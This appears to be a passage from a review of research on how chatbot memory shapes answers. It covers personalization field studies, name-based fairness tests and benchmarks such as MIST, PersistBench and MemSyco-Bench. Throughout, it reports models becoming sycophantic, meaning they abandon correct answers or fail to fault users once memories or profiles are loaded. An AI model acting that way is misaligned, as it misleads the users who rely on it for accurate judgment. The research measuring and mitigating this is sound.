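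Other answers varied little between users. ChatGPT included both Italian and Mexican among the five dinner cuisines it recommended for 378 of 387 users. The companion paper's measure of personalization is the share of recommendations outside the five most common. That share also includes chance variation, so even the paper's modest figures for some topics may overstate personalization.

The study's practical advice is sound, because a developer who tests a model only through the API will miss answers that real users get. Its explanation for the difference is personalization, which is plausible for recommendations but weak for factual questions. Repeating the study on the same accounts with memory off would show how much memory contributed.

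### OpenAI's study of names

An earlier OpenAI study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, October 2024), tested whether ChatGPT's answers changed with the user's name. This is a much narrower difference between users, but the study accounted for chance more carefully. Memory could carry a name from one chat to the next, and the user's name was the most common single memory. ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats at the time.

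The researchers took the first message of real chats and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. A language model then compared the answers for, say, a woman's name and a man's name, without being told which was which. It judged whether the difference matched a harmful stereotype.

One test message asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picked each meaning half the time regardless of the user's name, the woman would get education and the man engineering in 25% of pairs, which would look like a stereotype. The reverse would happen in another 25%. The researchers subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this case. Subtracting within-account disagreement in the procedure above also removes differences caused by chance.

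"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" found no statistically significant difference in answer quality between genders or races. In a random sample of English messages, fewer than 0.1% of response pairs, generated by changing only the user's name, showed harmful gender stereotypes. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when asked to write a story, while newer models averaged below 1% on every task. Human raters largely agreed with the judgments of the model used to detect stereotypes about gender, but less so about race.

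Answers may have differed between users more than these low rates suggest, because the study counted only harmful stereotypes, not harmless changes of topic or tone. It also looked only for differences between groups, so it would miss an assistant that treated two women named Ashley differently because one was a nurse and the other a pilot. OpenAI acknowledges that other information about a user probably matters too.

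The researchers supplied names either through memory or through custom instructions, and the measures of gender bias from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. The patterns of bias were therefore very similar, though a high correlation doesn't prove that the effects were equally large. For text as short as a name, the content seems to matter more than the feature that supplied it.

Later work has shown that the method used to simulate a user's identity can greatly exaggerate its effect. In the companion paper to the field study, the researchers added "Keep in mind that I am" and the user's race or gender to requests for films. Through the API, GPT-4o mini recommended *Little Women* to every simulated woman and no simulated men, and *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and 6% of simulated White users. Among the 400 real users, half of whom were Black, ChatGPT recommended *Black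 Panther* once.

Most differences between demographic groups in the field data weren't statistically significant. This fits OpenAI's finding that names have small effects, at least for the models of 2024 and 2025. But memory has since grown from a list of notes into profiles of up to several thousand tokens, and a test that changes only a name can't measure the effect of a whole profile.

### Comparing memory designs

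A short literature search found no published study comparing how differently assistants treat different users under the memory designs of real products, though it may have missed one. So far, the ranking of designs by memory load therefore reflects only how much personal text they use.

In the field study, Gemini's recommendations were slightly more varied than ChatGPT's. That doesn't show which memory design leads to more divergence, because the two groups also had different models and different users.

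*FORGETMENOT* comes closest to the missing comparison of how memory changes different assistants' answers to ordinary requests. In June and July 2026, the researchers created accounts for the same two invented people on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They tested the accounts with all memory on, with saved memory alone, and after deleting everything. But they measured what the assistants stored, disclosed and deleted, rather than how their answers changed.

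| Study | What it would need to measure divergence caused by memory |
| --- | --- |
| 800-user field study | Several repeats per user, and the same accounts with memory off |
| 2026 interface audit | Accounts with real or realistic histories, and memory on |
| OpenAI's study of names | Memories other than names, and a measure of all differences |
| *FORGETMENOT* | More than two people, and ordinary requests |

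Combining the last study's accounts with the audit's repeated questions would come close to measuring how differently an assistant treats different users. Sending 30 messages five times each for 20 invented people, with memory both on and off, would produce 6,000 answers per product. At the audit's self-imposed limit of 150 questions every three hours, one product would take five days. Writing a believable history for each person and loading it into every product would probably take longer.

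Because each product runs on its own model, the researchers would have to measure how much memory adds to divergence within each product before comparing them. They would still be comparing whole products, since a model that makes heavy use of a short profile could show more divergence than one that mostly ignores a long profile. Another obstacle is that some platforms' terms of service restrict automated use of their chat interfaces.

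## Experiments that change the memory and hold the question fixed

Researchers who can't control what ChatGPT remembers can call a language model through the API and write the memory text themselves. If they keep the question identical and change only the text about the user, any consistent change in the answers comes from that text. The 800-user study used real accounts but couldn't establish how much of the variety in the answers came from memory. These experiments can establish that, but they don't test the actual product.

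Most of these experiments test for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. Sycophancy suits this method because researchers can choose questions where they already know the user is wrong.

### A profile compared with two weeks of conversation

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at US colleges take their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers had built the chatbot on GPT-4.1 mini, and it kept each student's exchanges in one continuous conversation, which averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens.

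The researchers then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and rewrote them as short dilemmas that any student might describe. In all ten, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" Five models answered with one of the following in their context:

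- nothing except the dilemma
- synthetic conversations of the same length that had nothing to do with the student
- the student's own two weeks of conversation
- a memory profile that a model had distilled from that conversation

An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

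| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversation | Change with the profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The paper's headline figure of +45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the difference, in percentage points, between answers with a profile and answers with no context. The share of Gemini's answers that found no fault with the user rose from 30% without context to roughly 75% with a profile. The estimate applies to users who were neither men nor liberals, but the differences for other groups weren't statistically significant. Compared with the raw conversation, the profile added 33 points.

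For three of the five models, a profile had a much larger effect than the long conversation it came from. But the researchers supplied the profile inside a prompt that told the model to personalize its answer, and they suspect that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user.

Two other results fit that suspicion. Students rated how well Claude and GPT-4.1 mini understood their personalities, and better understanding didn't lead to significantly more sycophancy. The unrelated synthetic conversations also raised sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. If memory made an assistant equally flattering to everyone, its advice would get worse, but behavioral divergence wouldn't increase.

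Llama's results are less reliable than the others. Some of the long contexts made it produce gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations for that model.

### Political views that a model can infer

The same students also judged political explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini explained one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. For each topic, students saw one answer written with their conversation in the context and one written without it. They rated on a four-point scale how closely each answer matched their own views.

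Adding the conversation made no significant difference on average. The explanations moved toward a student's views only when the model could infer those views. Students rated Claude's guesses about their politics as accurate in 45% of cases and GPT-4.1 mini's in 71%. When a model inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher than when it could not infer them at all.

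Half a point on a four-point scale is a modest shift, but it means a liberal and a conservative could send the same neutral request and get explanations that each lean their way. Claude's current memory doesn't save political views unless the user opts in, so the model should have less evidence of them, though a user's other interests can also hint at their politics. Jain and colleagues tested only raw conversations in this experiment, so it's unclear whether a profile would have a stronger effect.

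### Notes that keep a mistake and lose the correction

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory services that developers can add to their chatbots. Its benchmark, MIST, uses about 600 short conversations created for the study, in which one model plays a user with a mistaken belief and another plays an assistant that politely corrects it. In one conversation, the user insists that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant explains that it pairs with thymine.

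A model then answers a multiple-choice question on the same point. Its context contains either the whole conversation or only the memories one of the services extracted from it. The researchers count how often a model that answered correctly with no context switches to the user's wrong answer.

In science and medicine, the increases were mostly small. GPT-5.2 switched in 1.5% of cases with the full conversation and 4.3% with Mem0. The effect was far larger on moral questions, which came from a collection of dilemmas where most people agree on the right choice:

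| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

Mem0 had the largest effect with the least text, an average of 47 tokens per moral question. Replacing the full conversation with Mem0's notes would leave much less memory text but make the answers worse.

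The main problem was that the services tended to extract the user's claims without the assistant's objections. When the simulated user eventually admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, presumably because the correction was in the user's own words.

The wording around the text also affected the models' answers. With minimal wording, models switched to the wrong moral answer in 27.7% of cases when given extracted memories and 12.6% when given the conversation. The rate for the conversation rose to 21.4% when the researchers presented it as memories. Behnam and colleagues found a similar effect when they relabeled earlier messages as "memories".

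Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0, using GPT-5.2, and checked each one against a separate test of factual recall:

| Version | Switched to the wrong moral answer | Correct on the recall test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
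| Prose summary of both sides instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries removed more than two thirds of the problem without hurting recall, but they aren't ready for a product because the researchers' version can't update an old summary when the user says something new. When the researchers included the assistant's messages, they labeled them as the user's to get Mem0 to read them. As a result, the notes often recorded the mistake and the correction as one muddled opinion.

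This gives Willison less reason to be relieved that ChatGPT's log of recent chats leaves out the model's bad ideas, because the log also leaves out the model's corrections. If a user argues with ChatGPT about a drug interaction and turns out to be wrong, the log could keep only the user's side.

### Memories that leak into unrelated subjects

*PersistBench* includes a test for "cross-domain leakage", in which a memory from one area of life influences an answer about another, even though the memory is irrelevant to the question. Considering someone's diabetes when planning their holiday is fine, because the memory is relevant.

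The benchmark has 200 cases that test for leakage and 200 that test whether stored beliefs make a model sycophantic. A model could do well on both by ignoring its memories, so another 100 cases require it to use one or more of them. Each case pairs a question with 4 to 16 invented memories. These are the results for four of the 18 models:

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failed to use a useful memory |
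| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o's low leakage is less impressive because it also missed about half of the useful memories. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both measures, so a model doesn't have to ignore useful memories to keep irrelevant ones out of its answers.

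The failure rates are weak evidence of how often leakage happens in ordinary chats, because the researchers searched for hard cases. They used a program that repeatedly altered the memories and questions to find combinations that made models fail, then kept the ones that also made other models fail. A case also counts as a failure if any one of three answers fails, so a model with a 53% failure rate might have failed in as few as 18% of its individual answers.

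In a control experiment, the researchers shuffled the memories among the cases at random, and leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Most leakage therefore depends on some link between the memory and the question, even a superficial one. Willison's dog picture fits this pattern, since his profile connected pelicans with Half Moon Bay.

### Sorting the memories or leaving some out

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, reused the *PersistBench* cases and changed how the memories were laid out. The usual format is a flat list. In the alternative, a model first sorts the same memories under headings such as health, finance and employment. The researchers also tried leaving memories out and adding instructions. These are averages for seven models:

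| What the model received | Leakage | Failed to use a useful memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Eleven fixed headings | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Headings that the sorting model could add to | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Flat list and an instruction to ignore memories unless necessary | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Only memories with wording similar in meaning to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Flexible headings reduced leakage in all seven models, by 8.8 points on average, without removing any information. Fixed headings reduced it in six models but slightly increased it in Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results are weak evidence that Claude's topics help reduce leakage, though the experiment used at most 16 memories and a real account may have hundreds.

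The instruction reduced leakage about three times as much as flexible headings did, but it also increased failures to use a useful memory by 8 points. That increase varied a lot between models. With the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from never missing a useful memory to missing 47% of them.

Selecting memories by similarity had the worst trade-off. It more than halved leakage, but the models then failed to use a useful memory in most cases. A useful memory can have little in common with the question. If the user asks "What should I order for the team lunch?", a strict filter would drop "User is vegetarian", the one memory that matters.

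Selection works better when a model chooses the memories. In a *PersistBench* experiment, this reduced leakage from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use a useful memory only from 19% to 27%. A product that fetches selected memories could therefore do well or badly, depending on how it selects them.

Neither grouping memories under headings nor having a model select them reduced sycophancy much, and with headings it stayed around 95%. This would make sense if the memory causing the sycophancy is on the same subject as the question. When someone who believes in a fad diet asks about nutrition, a heading called "Health" leads the model to that belief. Separating memories by project has the same weakness, since it can keep the diet out of a work project but not out of a project about health.

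### The right profile, the wrong profile and a long chat

Giving a model someone else's profile helps separate the effect of the information in a profile from the effect of having a profile at all. Jain and colleagues didn't test this, but Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta did, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people. Each message makes a claim, and the researchers recorded beforehand how well founded it was. An answer counted against the model only if it went along with a claim it should have challenged.

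One experiment tested 14 models with a one-paragraph profile that matched the person, a profile of someone else, or no profile. It separately varied whether 32,000 tokens of conversation came between the profile and the message, and what that conversation was about.

| Text before the message | Change in unwarranted agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Matching profile | +6.97 points |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
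| Science, math and programming chat | −1.45 |
| Chat containing personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Matching profile, then the science chat | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then the same person's chat | +3.53 |

The difference in results between the two profiles shows that the information itself affects the responses. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to measuring how responses differ between users, because the message stays the same while the person described changes. All 14 models agreed more when given a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

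Personal conversation increased agreement even when it came from a different invented person, so some of the effect can appear without accurate facts about the user. This fits what Jain and colleagues found with synthetic chats. The science chat reduced agreement here, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

Seven points is much less than the 45 that Jain and colleagues found for Gemini, but the studies measured different things. Jain and colleagues used only dilemmas in which the user was at fault and told the model to personalize. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a wide range of claims and averaged over 14 models, several of which rarely agreed when they shouldn't.

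The profile had its largest effect when it came directly before the message. A new chat starts roughly this way in a product that always loads a profile, so people who open one to get a fresh opinion may get the answer that their profile influences most. The influence probably weakens in a long chat as other text accumulates, although the product can insert fetched memories right next to a question at any point.

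### How much carries over to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

None of these experiments ran inside the three products, and the companies don't offer their memory features through the API. The experiments show what a model can do when its context contains certain text. Applying the results to a product also requires knowing how closely that text resembles what the product supplies.

| Experiment | Closest real design | Main difference |
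| --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues' profiles | Claude's old daily summary or ChatGPT's profile | The researchers wrote their own extraction prompt |
| MIST | Saved facts | The services are not the ones in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini |
| *PersistBench* | ChatGPT's original saved list | Invented memories, chosen to cause failures |
| Hannoon and colleagues' headings | Claude's topics | All the memories load, and there are few of them |
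| Bhattacharjee and colleagues' profiles | A short background profile | One paragraph about an invented person |

No row resembles Gemini's use of email and photos, although Google's own list of failures shows that over-personalization occurs there too.

Synthetic users are good enough to show that a mechanism exists. If 47 tokens of notes can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, it doesn't matter much that a model played the user. But synthetic users are poor evidence of how often this happens, because real people mostly don't defend misconceptions or ask questions that a search program designed to trip up a model. Only Jain and colleagues used real people's histories, from 38 students over two weeks.

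These results are also a poor basis for ranking the products. GPT-5.2 leaked far less than Gemini 3 Pro on *PersistBench*, but both models received the same instructions, based on text that users had extracted from ChatGPT. In the real products, each company writes its own instructions. One instruction halved leakage in Hannoon and colleagues' experiment, so the unpublished wording around the memories could easily reverse the order. The companies have since replaced most of the tested models.

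The comparisons within each experiment are more likely to hold up, because the same model answered the same question with different memory text. The best-supported finding is that notes that omit corrections can mislead a model, which happened with three services and nearly every model. The advantage of raw history over profiles is less certain. It disappeared for two of the five models Jain and colleagues tested, and the personalization prompt could explain part of it for the others.

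### Differences that users want

Behavioral divergence can be a good thing. A vegetarian and a meat eater should get different recipes, and advice on whether to lease or buy a car may properly depend on how far the user drives. But every user should get the same answer about which city is the capital of Australia. A measurement that adds wanted and unwanted differences together can't show whether memory is working.

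Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, divide the cases according to what a memory should be allowed to do:

| Role of the memory | Example |
| --- | --- |
| It isn't evidence | Liking a city doesn't make it a capital |
| It applies only in some situations | A taste for short texts shouldn't cut required details from a team report |
| Better evidence outweighs it | A favorite laptop shouldn't beat one with better specifications |
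| A newer memory replaces it | The user has since changed their preference |
| It should shape the answer | The user wants a recommendation that suits them |

In the first three cases, the answer gets worse when a memory determines it. Xiang and colleagues tested this by adding one familiar but incorrect memory to factual questions, such as a user recalling from school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

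Whether a switch is an error is less clear-cut for MIST's moral questions. MIST reasonably counts it as one, because the dilemmas were chosen for broad agreement about the right action. But someone with an unusual moral view might want advice that takes it into account. An assistant could explain how the user's own principles apply and still say where most people would disagree.

The user is the best judge of matters of taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on their own memories and the other didn't. With an ordinary instruction to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time, and otherwise saw no difference. When the instruction encouraged the model to personalize whenever possible, those figures were 34.6%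 and 49.3%.

The researchers had selected the questions where memory changed the answer most, so the result shows that large changes aren't reliably improvements, not that memory is useless in everyday chats. With the ordinary instruction, people tended to prefer answers that used memory from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.2, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred answers without memory by about two to one.

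Preferences are a limited measure because people may like an answer that flatters them and may choose inconsistently. When ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later, they favored the same answer only 68% of the time.

Asking a model to judge instead introduces a different bias. In cases where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2, judging with access to the same memories, chose it 67% of the time. A company that tuned its memory system on such judgments could end up with more personalization than its users want.
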